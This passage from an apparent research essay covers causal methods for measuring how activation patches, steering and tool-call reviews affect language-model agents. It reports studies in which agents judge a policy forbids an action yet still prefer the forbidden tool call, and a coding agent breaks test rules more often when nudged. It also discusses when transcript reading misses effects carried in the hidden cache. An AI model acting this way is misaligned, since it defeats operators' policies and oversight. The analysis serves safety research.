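If they are right, a large direct effect can correctly describe a component's own output but overstate how much the answer depended on that component. Suppose a component adds 1 logit and a second component, already active before the intervention, cancels 0.7 of it. The first component's direct effect is 1, but removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.3, which is all the pair contributed before the intervention.

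The gap between the two effects also varies with the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence, in six models from the same family. They compared the models where the disabled heads' direct contribution was 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. For this task at least, total effects get closer to direct effects as models grow.

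A model that writes at length can also use its text to recover from an intervention. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that switching off three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a visual matching task to chance. When the same model reasoned in writing first, it got 100 per cent right. If we measured only the final answer after free reasoning, the intervention would seem to have had no effect.

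### Scoring long replies

Several recent methods extend direct effects from one token to a whole reply. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied which connections inside a model carry the effect of a vector that makes it refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. They added the vector at every position, generated a steered reply by greedy decoding, and then fed that reply back in with and without steering. They treated each position of the reply as a separate sample. The outcome m was the logit of the token the steered model preferred at that position, minus the logit of the token the unsteered model preferred.

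Patching every connection in turn would have been too slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the result from gradients. For a connection from the output u of one component to the input v of a later one,

effect ≈ (u_steered − u_unsteered) · ∂m/∂v,

with the gradient averaged over ten steering strengths. They averaged the scores over positions and replies, and kept the highest-scoring connections. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections, depending on the model, were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering's effect on m. The remaining connections recovered almost none of it.

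These scores describe how steering affects the next token given the reply so far. They don't include each token's effect on later tokens. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", even the unsteered model may go on refusing, and Cheng and colleagues leave out positions where the steered and unsteered models have the same top token. The selected connections are therefore those that matter where steering still changes the top token.

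The direct effect can also depend on which run the fixed text comes from. Cheng and colleagues mainly fixed the steered reply, but they also ran the analysis on the unsteered reply. In the risky-word example, weighting by the words that the patched agent writes gives a direct effect of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31 instead of 0.16.

For one of their main claims, they returned to free generation and let the steered model write while holding its attention weights at their unsteered levels. This reduced steering success by only 8.83 per cent on average, compared with 64 per cent when they held the values that attention reads. Both figures are total effects of altered forms of steering, and they agree with the fixed-text analysis, in which almost none of the top connections led into the attention weights.

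Generative Causal Mediation, a method from Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, compares two fixed replies instead of following one. The researchers ask a model "What is time?" once with an instruction to answer in prose and once in verse, and save both replies. They then run the prose prompt, give one attention head the activation it had under the verse prompt, and calculate

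score = log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply).

The log probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a head can score highly just by making many tokens slightly more likely. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call the result an indirect effect, because the head passes on part of the effect of changing the prompt. But if the treatment is the patch to the head, the result is a direct effect, because both replies stay fixed.

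They also tested whether the scores predict what happens in free generation. Across three models and three tasks (refusal, sycophancy and verse), they steered the top-ranked heads and had another model judge the new replies. Steering succeeded 40 per cent of the time on average, against 34 per cent for heads chosen by a simple classifier and 27 per cent for heads chosen at random. The fixed-text scores carry over to free generation, but their advantage is modest, and the classifier did better in some settings. When heads were scored on the same fixed replies by setting each one to zero, instead of giving it the verse activation, steering succeeded 26 per cent of the time, no better than with heads chosen at random.

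In the third method, the intermediate steps contain no text. Li, Bai and colleagues (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) studied models that reason by feeding hidden states back into themselves, six times in their experiments, before answering in words. They set the state at step t to zero, recomputed the later steps, and made the model answer from step s. They used teacher forcing, fixing the answer text to the correct answer, so that variation between sampled answers would not affect the measurements. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token probabilities with and without the change, and averaged it over questions to get one entry, W(t, s), of an influence matrix.

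On mathematics problems, at least 60 per cent of the total influence in comparison models that reason in words went from one step to the next. The hidden-state models had many more strong links between distant steps, which Li and colleagues interpret as influence that bypasses the steps in between. But their method holds only the answer fixed. Because they recompute steps 2 to 5 after changing step 1, a large W(1, 6) may reflect influence that passed through all of those steps. To show a bypass, they would have to measure the direct effect of step 1 on step 6, which requires holding the intermediate states fixed too.

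### Steering a judgment under a fixed verdict

The best example of what a direct effect can reveal comes from *Says Block, Still Acts* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who noticed that agents sometimes correctly judge that a policy forbids an action but still prefer to take it. In their simulated workspace, a model sees a task, some facts and several possible tool calls, one of which would complete the task but break the policy. The transcript contains the verdict "Safety judgment: BLOCK", followed by a request for a final action.

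Chen and colleagues patched the hidden state once, just before the verdict, with a direction that pushes the model towards BLOCK. They supplied the word BLOCK in every run, patched or not, so they were measuring a controlled direct effect. The outcome was how strongly the model preferred the forbidden call to the alternatives, based on the average log probability per token. They used 60 scenarios per model, of kinds that they had left out when deriving the directions. Positive numbers are shifts in the safe direction, and brackets contain 95 per cent intervals:

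| Model | Shift in verdict | Shift in action preference | Action shift minus that of a random patch | Action shift from a patch at the action query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.173 [4.065, 4.279] | 0.0009 | 0.0013 [−0.0001, 0.0028] | 0.0435 |
| Gemma3-27B | 18.729 [18.121, 19.321] | −0.0001 | −0.0013 [−0.0035, 0.0008] | 0.2118 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 6.033 [5.983, 6.083] | 0.0013 | −0.0001 [−0.0012, 0.0009] | 0.0944 |

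The patch strongly shifted the verdict in all 60 scenarios for every model, but it shifted the later action no more reliably than a random patch of the same size. Even at the upper ends of the intervals, the effect specific to the judgment direction would be about 6 per cent of the effect in the last column for Qwen, 1 per cent for Mistral and 0.4 per cent for Gemma.

The comparison with the last column is fairer than the one with the verdict, because the verdict is a single word while the action score is an average over a whole tool call. It is still imperfect, because the patch in the last column acts where the model chooses its action, and the earlier patch can reach that point only through the cache. The last column shows that the outcome measure can respond, but patching some other direction at the earlier position might also have changed the action. The study also scored preferences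 instead of sampling actions, so it doesn't show how many forbidden calls either patch would have prevented.

A second experiment avoids artificial directions. Chen and colleagues paired each scenario with a version in which the policy allowed the action, then swapped the two versions' hidden states just before the verdict, in both directions. With the word BLOCK fixed, the action preference again barely moved. They then let the model write the verdict from the swapped state. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the written verdict, and in those cases the action preference moved by 0.135 [0.117, 0.152] towards that of the other scenario. In the 110 cases where the word stayed the same, the preference moved by −0.0007.

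With the verdict free to change, the average effect over all 120 swaps is therefore about 0.011. Holding the word fixed shows that nearly all of this effect runs through the written verdict, in the few swaps where it changes. A reader who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the judgment state has a weak influence on the action in general, and one who saw only the direct effect might wrongly conclude that it has none.

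### Text the patched model would rarely write

The main objection to direct effects is that they can pair a patch with text that the patched model would rarely produce. The natural direct effect of 0.16 gives a weight of 0.8 to the case where the risky word is absent, although the patched agent omits the word only 30 per cent of the time. The problem gets worse as the text gets longer. If a patched model would keep each token of the original text with probability 0.98, it would reproduce a 100-token passage only 13 per cent of the time. The researcher would then be measuring the model's behaviour in a situation that is rare in use, and the model might also be reacting to the mismatch between its altered state and the text.

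This problem is more serious for some patches than for others. In the main experiment of Chen and colleagues, the patch pushes towards BLOCK and the fixed word is also BLOCK. They also tested a patch towards ALLOW, with the word still fixed to BLOCK. The action shifts remained small, at 0.0006 for Qwen, 0.0062 for Gemma and 0.0004 for Mistral, so the near-zero result doesn't seem to depend on the patch matching the fixed word.

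Mahale proposes a check on how plausible the fixed continuation is, and illustrates it with a simple simulated agent with no language model and two relevant steps. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later step carries out the decision, copying the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and reversing it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. In the original run both are 1, so the outcome is 1. Mahale finds the direct effect of the retrieval by redrawing its value while holding the later step at 1.

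For each new draw, he asks how likely the later step was to produce the pinned value on its own. The simulated probability was 0.899 when the new draw matched the original retrieval and 0.097 when it differed. Pooling the two cases gives 0.483, but this figure is uninformative. If the later step copies with probability q, the pooled figure is in theory (q + (1 − q))/2, which is one half for any q.

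The low plausibility figure is the one that matters, because it describes the case that produces the entire direct effect. The effect is zero when the new draw matches the original, but the outcome falls from 1 to 0.5 when the draws differ, and averaging the two cases gives the direct effect of −0.25. When the draws differ, the pinned continuation would occur only about one time in ten. Mahale therefore recommends reporting the plausibility figures for the two cases separately. Where the figure for differing draws is low, he would treat the rest of the total effect, which runs through later steps, as known only within bounds.

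The same check takes almost no extra compute for a patch to activations, because the forward pass that gives the direct effect also gives the patched model's probability for every token of the fixed text. A researcher can report these probabilities next to the effect and look for tokens where they drop sharply. In the risky-word example they are 0.7 where the text contains the word and 0.3 where it doesn't, so neither direct effect was measured on a very unlikely text. A low probability matters less if something outside the model will impose the text, as the company's filter does. The filter puts "archive" in the patched model's context however unlikely the model was to generate it, so the company needs the controlled direct effect of 0.1.

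## The case for per-step effects with a stated rule for later steps

Suppose the company drops the filter and tries steering instead. It has a vector that makes the file-server agent more cautious, and it can apply the vector at two moments: while the agent writes its plan, and just before the agent issues the deletion command. The probability of harm depends on both choices:

| | Not steered at the deletion | Steered at the deletion |
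|---|---|---|
| Not steered at the plan | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Steered at the plan | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If nobody steers at the deletion, steering at the plan lowers the probability of harm by 0.30. If the company always steers at the deletion, steering at the plan lowers it by only 0.05, because the later steering would have prevented most of the harm. If a coin flip decides whether to steer at the deletion, the reduction is 0.175. The agent, the vector and the moment are the same in all three cases, so an estimate of the effect of steering at the plan is incomplete unless it also states the rule for steering at the deletion.

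The definition of the blip effect includes that rule, which makes it the natural estimand for decisions made partway through a run. An operator watching the agent write its plan can't change what the agent has already done, but usually knows which safeguards will operate later and wants to know whether intervening now is worthwhile given them.

### Defining the blip effect

Let Hₜ be the history at intervention point t: the task, everything observed so far, every earlier decision to intervene or not, and the action the agent is now proposing. Let π be the regime for all later points. Y(1; π) is the final outcome if someone intervenes at t and follows π afterwards, and Y(0; π) is the outcome if they don't intervene at t but still follow π afterwards. Sawarni and colleagues define the blip effect at history h as

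b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | Hₜ = h].

The agent and its tools respond freely after point t, so a blip is a total effect with a fixed past and a stated rule for future interventions. The total effect of 0.51 in the risky-word example is a blip whose history is everything up to position t and whose rule is never to patch again.

Two runs of an agent rarely share exactly the same history. Sawarni and colleagues therefore average the blip over a group of similar points, such as every point at which a customer-service agent proposes to cancel an order. They estimate this average under two rules for later points. The first decides later interventions by the experiment's coin flips, and the second allows none. In the file-server example, the blip at the plan is −0.175 under the first rule and −0.30 under the second.

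They also estimate the gain of a whole policy, which compares intervening at every point in the group with never intervening. Steering at both moments has a gain of 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. The company needs this figure to decide what to build, whereas the blips are more useful to an operator in the middle of a run.

### Micro-randomized trials and excursion effects

The experimental design comes from mobile health, where researchers want to know when a phone should prompt its owner to exercise or to resist a cigarette. In a micro-randomized trial, they randomize each participant many times, often hundreds. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, analyses one such trial, HeartSteps, which followed 37 sedentary adults for six weeks. Five times a day, the app suggested a short walk or a stretch with probability 0.6, provided the participant was not driving or walking and the phone was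 online. Each participant had 210 decision points, about 80 per cent of which met these conditions.

Qian's estimand compares two policies that both follow the trial's randomization at every point except t. At t, one policy always sends the suggestion if the participant is eligible, and the other never does. The effect is called a "causal excursion effect" because each policy departs from the trial's protocol only at t. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) also includes rules for later treatments in its definition of the effect. The blip with randomized continuation is close to Qian's effect, but Qian averages over the past as well as the future unless the analyst conditions on part of the history.

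This averaging makes the problem manageable, because 210 on-or-off treatments have 2²¹⁰ possible sequences, and no trial could estimate an effect for each. But the average effect depends on how likely the trial is to give the treatment at each step. Qian gives the example of messages that become a burden. Suppose that each message adds 1 to the outcome, but each pair of consecutive messages takes away 0.5. A message in the middle of the trial has two neighbours, each sent with probability p, so its average effect is 1 − p. The effect is therefore 0.8 in a trial that sends messages with probability 0.2 and 0.2 in one that sends them with probability 0.8, and both values are correct for their own trials.

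In another of Qian's examples, a treatment makes the participant ineligible for later treatments that would have helped, so its long-term effect includes the loss of those treatments. Similarly, if a patch makes an agent finish early, its long-term effect includes the loss of any later patches that would have been useful.

For HeartSteps, Qian estimated the effect of a suggestion in the first five weeks on the average daily step count in the sixth. Averaged over the five weeks, one suggestion added 69 steps, with a 95 per cent interval from −107 to 245. In a model where the effect changes steadily over time, the first suggestion added 344 steps [−74, 761], and the effect fell by 3.4 steps with each decision point [−0.7, 7.5]. Qian takes this as a sign that early prompts matter more for forming a habit, but all three intervals include zero. The app kept sending suggestions during the sixth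 week, and Qian notes that the effects could have been different if it had stopped.

Randomized continuation is the easiest rule to estimate under, because the data already follow it. At any given history the coin decides who gets the intervention, so the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the effect. To reduce the noise, Sawarni and colleagues train a model m(h, a) to predict the final outcome from the history h and the current assignment a. With a fair coin, each intervention point then contributes

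D = m(h, 1) − m(h, 0) + 2A(Y − m(h, 1)) − 2(1 − A)(Y − m(h, 0)),

where A is 1 if the coin called for an intervention and 0 if not. The first two terms are the predicted effect. The others correct it, using the prediction error for the condition that actually occurred. The average of D is correct even if the predictions are poor, because the experimenters know the coin's probabilities. Poor predictions only make the interval wider.

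### Structural nested mean models and g-estimation

Few companies would deploy an agent with random interventions, so the blip with no later interventions is often more relevant. Robins's method estimates it from all the runs by subtracting the effects of later interventions from each run's outcome. An analyst could instead use only the runs with no later interventions, but if a fair coin decides whether to intervene at each of ten later points, only about one run in 1,024 qualifies.

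He developed two tools for this, which Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, review. A structural nested mean model has one equation for each step, and each equation gives the effect of treatment at that step when no treatment follows. For the file-server agent, let a₁ and a₂ be 1 if the company steers at the plan and at the deletion. The model is

effect of steering at the deletion = (ψ₁ + ψ₂a₁)a₂

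effect of steering at the plan, with none later = ψ₀a₁.

The term ψ₂ lets the effect of steering at the deletion depend on whether the agent was steered at the plan. G-estimation finds the coefficients by working backwards from the last step. Suppose the company runs the agent many times and flips a fair coin at each of the two moments to decide whether to steer. Among runs without steering at the plan, steering at the deletion lowers harm from 0.50 to 0.15, so ψ₁ is −0.35. Among runs with steering at the plan, it lowers harm from 0.20 to 0.10, an effect of −0.10, so ψ₂ is −0.10 − (−0.35) = 0.25.

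We then subtract these effects from the outcomes of every run that had steering at the deletion. The averages rise from 0.15 and 0.10 to 0.50 and 0.20, the harm rates those runs would have had without that steering. Vansteelandt and Joffe call this "blipping down". All outcomes now reflect no steering at the deletion, so comparing the runs with and without steering at the plan gives ψ₀ = 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30.

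Real histories vary too much for a separate comparison at each one, so the analyst assumes that the blip is a simple function of a few features, such as the proposed tool and whether an earlier call failed. The analyst then uses g-estimation to find coefficients that leave the corrected outcome unrelated to the current coin flip, given the history. This works because correctly removing the effects of the current and later interventions leaves only the untreated outcome, which cannot be related to the coin flip.

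The same blips add up to the effect of a whole policy if each is measured with the policy's earlier steering in place and no steering afterward. Steering at the plan, with none later, has an effect of −0.30. Steering at the deletion, after also steering at the plan, adds −0.10, so steering at both has a total effect of −0.40. Adding the effects of steering at each moment alone, −0.30 and −0.35, would instead give −0.65, a reduction larger than the total harm that occurs without steering.

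Sawarni and colleagues use a general version of this sum, adapted from Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*. If V(π) is the average outcome under policy π, then

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) b(Hₜ; π)],

where the average is over runs of the randomized experiment, and π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy would intervene at that history and 0 if not. The formula replaces coin flips with the policy one step at a time, starting from the last. It adds the blip where the policy would have intervened and the coin did not, subtracts it where the coin intervened and the policy would not have, and changes nothing where they agree. All the intermediate regimes cancel, and mathematicians call such a sum telescoping.

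In the file-server example, the average harm under coin flips is 0.2375. Changing the deletion step to "always steer" lowers it by 0.1125, and changing the plan step as well lowers it by another 0.025, to the 0.10 in the bottom right cell of the table. The same calculation for "never steer" gives 0.50. We can therefore evaluate many policies from one randomized data set, including policies that nobody has run.

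### Randomized reviews and messages in three benchmarks

Sawarni and colleagues applied this design to AI agents in November 2026. They randomized tool-call reviews in two experiments and messages in a third, but did not randomize patches.

In τ-bench Retail, an agent handles simulated customers' orders under a shop's rules. The researchers ran 228 tasks, half from the benchmark and half their own variants, ten times each, for 2,280 runs per agent. Before each tool call, a coin flip determined whether the call went ahead directly or went first to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task.

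For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, reviews increased success on average for both look-up calls and calls that change records. The intervals for the effect were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included zero for changing payments. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all look-up calls was close to zero, but reviewing calls that fetch account details had a positive effect.

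The Retail experiment also tested the telescoping formula. Sawarni and colleagues chose nine policies, each of which reviews only one type of call. They used the formula to estimate each policy's gain for the GPT-5 nano agent from the randomized runs, then ran each policy directly for 456 rollouts. Both methods gave gains above zero for all nine policies, and the directly measured gain was inside the formula's 95 per cent interval for eight of them. This is good evidence that the formula works for these policies, although wide intervals make such a test easier to pass.

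ToolSandbox is a simulated phone with contacts, messages, reminders and settings. It has 33 tools, which the researchers sorted into 49 overlapping groups, and its outcome score gives partial credit. Each agent was run 3,096 times. For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing calls in the category "time and calculations" raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points [−0.2, 3.8] when later reviews stayed random. Within that category, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points [1.2, 12.6].

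The second figure needs some caution because the intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. If 49 groups had no true effect, we would still expect two or three to have a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues suggest treating such results as candidates for a separate trial.

In the third experiment, the researchers wanted to find when an agent is easiest to corrupt. They used ImpossibleBench, in which some coding problems have tests that contradict each other. The agent, based on Qwen3.5 Flash, could submit code up to six times or report that the tests were inconsistent, but was not allowed to edit the tests. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether it received a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules. The outcome was a detected violation, so a positive effect means more violations.

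Across 1,218 runs, the adversarial note raised the violation rate by 3.3 percentage points [0.6, 6.1] after the first failure and by 9.4 points [2.9, 15.9] after the fifth. It raised the rate by 5.7 points [2.3, 9.2] when at least 80 per cent of the tests passed, and by 0.3 points [−1.7, 2.2] when fewer than half did.

The difference of 6.1 points is too uncertain to show that the agent is three times as corruptible at the end as at the start. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 13. The runs that reach a fifth failure are also unusual, because in them the agent has not yet succeeded, given up or been caught.

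The rule for later notes also matters here. No notes follow the fifth failure, but up to four more can follow the first. If those later notes stay random, an agent that keeps failing has a 94 per cent chance of receiving at least one later adversarial note, whatever the first coin flip was. Part of the difference between 9.4 and 3.3 points could therefore come from the rule for later notes rather than from the agent's state after one failure or five.

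ImpossibleBench also illustrates how a blip can differ from a policy gain. One group consists of agents that have already received an adversarial note, and another note could have a large effect on them. But a policy that sends notes only to this group never sends a first note, so the group stays empty and the policy's gain is zero by definition.

With randomized continuation, the estimates rely on little beyond the randomization itself. Estimates for no later interventions, or for whole policies, also require the assumed form of the blip to be correct, and Sawarni and colleagues warn that their intervals may otherwise miss the true effect. A model that fits well under random continuation could still be wrong under another rule. Sawarni and colleagues also note that they tested relatively small models, on benchmarks that the strongest ones may already have mastered.

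### A linear example of carry-over

For patches, the simplest account of how an intervention affects later steps is a linear one. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use such an account to analyse steering. They measure a token's alignment, meaning how far its hidden state points in the desired direction, in standard deviations from a typical value. Their model for the alignment s of the next token is

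sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + (1 − φ)β + gmₜ + noise,

where mₜ is 1 if the researcher steers token t and 0 if not. The persistence φ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, g is the push from steering, and β is the level to which alignment returns without steering.

If φ = 0.8 and g = 0.5 (values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy), steering one token raises the alignment of the next by 0.5, that of the one after by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, then by 0.32, 0.256 and so on. These effects sum to 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5, so a researcher who measured only the next token would see a fifth of the total effect.

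In linear models of this kind, Lewis and Syrgkanis prove that the effect of a fixed sequence of treatments on the final outcome is the sum of the separate per-step effects. If a researcher steers every token for a long time, the final token's alignment includes 0.5 from the most recent push, 0.4 from the one before, and so on, which again adds up to 2.5. Each push contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which the contributions are added or what else the researcher steers.

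Even here, the later rule matters if it responds to what the model does. Suppose a controller decides which later tokens to steer, and its probability of steering falls by 0.4 for each unit of alignment. The first push raises alignment by 0.5, so the controller becomes 0.2 less likely to steer the next token, which lowers the expected push on that token by 0.1. The effects are now 0.5, 0.3, 0.18 and so on, and they total 1.25, half what they would if the controller did not respond to alignment.

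The simple sum fails when the response is not linear. Suppose the agent changes its behaviour only if alignment rises more than 1 above its usual level. Steering one token raises alignment by 0.5, which doesn't change the behaviour. Steering three tokens in a row brings it to 0.5, then 0.9, then 1.22 above the usual level, and the behaviour changes. The simple sum misses this change because steering each token alone has no effect on behaviour, so the three effects add up to zero.

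Saturation causes the opposite error, making the sum of the separate effects too large. Eshraghi and colleagues cap how far a hidden state can move in the steering direction, so a push on a token that is already close to the cap does little. Sampling adds another complication because a small rise in alignment can make the model draw a different word. That word stays in the context, and its influence may not fade by a fifth with each token.

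Some evidence suggests that per-token effects vary. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered a small share of tokens in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens they chose changed behaviour two to three times as much as random ones. As they point out, if every steered token shifted alignment equally, the choice of tokens would make no difference for a given number of steered tokens.

The telescoping sum still works in these cases because each blip is defined given the history. In the threshold example with no later steering, the blips for the first and second tokens are zero, and the blip for the third, given that the researcher has already steered the first two, is the whole effect. Per-step effects therefore remain meaningful under nonlinearity, but an analyst can't measure each one in an otherwise untouched run and add them up.

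### Why logs of conditional steering mislead

If a company already steers its agent, estimating the effect from existing logs instead of a new experiment usually gives the wrong answer, because most systems that steer selectively do so where problems are expected. For example, the simplest method that Eshraghi and colleagues propose steers the least aligned tokens, so the steered tokens were worse than the others to begin with.

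Suppose that half of an agent's steps are risky. Without steering, 50 per cent of the risky steps fail and 10 per cent of the others do. A gate steers 90 per cent of the risky steps and 10 per cent of the others, and steering lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points everywhere. Out of every 100 steps, the log contains:

| | Steered | Not steered |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 45 steps, 40% fail | 5 steps, 50% fail |
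| Other steps | 5 steps, 0% fail | 45 steps, 10% fail |
| All steps | 50 steps, 36% fail | 50 steps, 14% fail |

Steered steps fail 22 percentage points more often than unsteered ones, even though steering prevents failures in both rows, so an engineer who looked only at the bottom row would turn off a safeguard that works.

If the log also records which steps were risky, the engineer can compare steered and unsteered steps within each row and get the right answer of −10 points. This works for a single step, but with many steps, earlier steering may affect how risky a later step is. Suppose steering one step turns a later step from risky to ordinary, lowering the later failure rate from 50 to 10 per cent. An analysis that compares only runs with equally risky later steps omits this entire 40-point benefit.

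This is the same mistake as adjusting for employment status in the studies of exposed workers. The g-formula avoids it, and *Estimating Average Causal Effects from Patient Trajectories* (Frauen, Hatt and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that works backwards from the last step. G-estimation also avoids it, because it estimates each treatment's effect using only the history before that treatment and removes the effects of later treatments separately.

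Neither method can estimate the effect of steering at risky steps if the gate steers all of them, because the log then has no unsteered risky steps for comparison. The effect in the example can be estimated only because the gate leaves 10 per cent of risky steps unsteered. A company can guarantee such comparisons by randomly overriding the gate at a small share of steps and recording the probability of steering at every step. Analysts can then use those probabilities to weight the steps, without knowing everything that makes a step risky.

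### From tool-call reviews to patches

The same experimental design would work for patches if the researchers fixed the layer, direction and strength of the patch in advance, because a blip compares one specific treatment with its absence. They would also have to define any groups, such as "tokens with low alignment", from activations read before the coin flip. Otherwise, the patch would help determine which group a token belongs to.

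Choosing the intervention points is harder. The Retail analysis had to allow for at most 28 earlier decisions per run, whereas a long answer has thousands of tokens, most of which probably have very small effects. Flipping a coin at every token is easy, and Eshraghi and colleagues do this in one of their baselines, but they compare whole continuations and do not estimate the effect of each flip. Randomizing at the start of each sentence or tool call and steering for a fixed span may be more practical. Sawarni and colleagues suggest choosing points by meaning, for example when an agent contradicts an earlier statement, which would require a reliable way to detect these moments during the run.

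Patching also has an advantage over reviewing the calls of a closed model, because researchers who can patch a model can usually save its cache too. They can then return to the same history many times, continue with and without the patch under any rule for later steps, and average the outcomes in each case. The difference between the averages estimates the blip at that history without assuming a formula for it. For an agent, researchers must also restore the files, databases and other tools to their state at that point.

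Finally, the log has to include every earlier patch. A review affects the agent only through readable text, so a transcript contains nearly everything that later steps depend on. But after a patch, two runs with identical transcripts can have different caches, and the next patch may affect them differently. Leaving earlier patches out of the history is a more serious omission when the cache carries more of their effect.

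## Does the effect travel through the text or through the cache?

Whether the company can guard against harm from its patched file-server agent by reading what the agent writes depends on how the patch changes behaviour. If the patch acts only by changing words, everything that leads the agent to delete a file is in the transcript, and a careful reader could in principle find it, even if the words look innocent. If part of the effect passes through the altered cache, two agents can have identical transcripts up to the moment of deletion and still differ in how likely they are to delete, and reading the transcripts would not reveal the difference.

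In published work, some patches seem to act almost entirely through the generated text, while others still affect a model's choice when every word is the same.

### Splitting a patch in two

An experimenter can separate a patch's effect on the next token from its effect on the cache by running the pass at position t twice, once with the patch and once without. To pass on only the change in words, they draw the token from the patched run's probabilities but keep the unpatched run's cache entries. To pass on only the change in the cache, they do the reverse. Together with the ordinary patched and unpatched runs, this makes four conditions, and in the risky-word example the harm rates are:

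| | Cache unaltered | Cache altered by the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Word drawn without the patch | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Word drawn with the patch | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The 0.38, for example, is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1. Changing only the word raises harm from 0.18 to 0.38, so the effect through the text is 0.20. Changing the cache adds 0.31 if the patched model chose the word and 0.16 if the unpatched model did.

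Biostatisticians call these separable effects. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain the idea with cigarettes. The natural direct effect of smoking on heart attacks is the part that doesn't run through high blood pressure. It depends on how many people would have heart attacks if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. A trial of ordinary cigarettes can't observe this, because nobody can both smoke and not smoke. But suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then be in that condition, so a trial of such cigarettes could measure the effect.

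*Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) describes an ideal experiment with four arms, one for each combination of the two components. Medical trials usually have only two of these arms, because each patient gets the whole drug or none of it, and the components can be very hard to separate. For example, statins may reduce both dementia and early death by lowering cholesterol. To separate these effects, Stensrud and colleagues imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small blood vessels of the brain. In a language model, an experimenter can run all four arms by making a small change to the code.

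Splitting the patch at a single step still doesn't show what a reader of the whole transcript would miss. In the arm that changes only the cache, the agent draws its next word as usual, but the altered cache can change any word after that. The 0.34 therefore includes rollouts in which the agent wrote something alarming a few tokens later. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) gives the general condition: separable effects are direct and indirect effects only when neither component affects common causes of the two events under study. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) describes a similar problem when the treatment affects something that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Later words create this problem here because the altered cache can change them, and they influence both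 what the agent writes next and what it finally does. To find out what a reader would miss, the experimenter has to keep every word up to the decision fixed and change only the cache.

### Rebuilding the cache without steering

An unsteered model's cache depends only on its tokens, so an experimenter can change the cache while holding the words fixed. If the experimenter feeds a steered transcript back into the unsteered model, the new cache reflects the steering only through its effect on the words.

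In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) tested this property by giving two 8-billion-parameter models background passages either as text in the prompt or as a precomputed cache. Across 700 questions, the two methods always led to the same answers. But the tokens have to match exactly, including the special markers that divide a conversation into turns. When Pustovit left these markers out of the cached version, accuracy fell by about six percentage points. A similar mistake in a rebuilt cache could look like a hidden-state effect. One way to check for this is to rebuild the cache a second time with steering on at the original positions, which should reproduce the original result.

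Pustovit also edited caches directly, adding the difference between the cached values for careful and careless code. This raised the code's average error-handling score, on a scale from 0 to 9, from 0.60 to 1.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 for Llama-3.1-8B. Putting the code examples in the prompt as text worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80. Like the cache edits of Belitsky and colleagues, this experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary steering vector's effect runs through the cache.

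### A choice between two meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser measured both channels in the same sessions. Their steering vector represents valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is). To build it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 448 short first-person passages, half about pleasant states such as relief and half about unpleasant ones such as dread. They took the difference between the average activations for the two halves, then removed the ten directions in which activations for neutral passages vary most. They added the resulting vector at each model's middle layer. A dose of 1 pushes towards pleasant and −1 towards unpleasant, and both are near the largest size at which each model still wrote coherently.

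Each session involves two zones with arbitrary labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. In twelve turns, six for each zone, the researchers tell the model which zone it is in and ask for a few sentences about its experience there. They steer the model during every turn about one zone, picked at random, and leave it alone during the others. Then they switch the steering off and ask which zone it wants to continue in. The outcome is the choice margin,

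m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone),

which is positive if the model prefers the steered zone. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one extra nat multiplies the odds of choosing the steered zone by about 2.7.

In the first design, the model writes the descriptions under steering, and the researchers calculate the margin twice, once with the original cache and once with a cache rebuilt without steering. In 300 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, the model that Berg and Kaiser report most fully, positive steering made the descriptions more pleasant. The margin rose with the dose even with the rebuilt cache, so the words alone shifted the choice. The margin generally rose more steeply with the original cache, and the gap between the two margins is the effect through the hidden-state channel.

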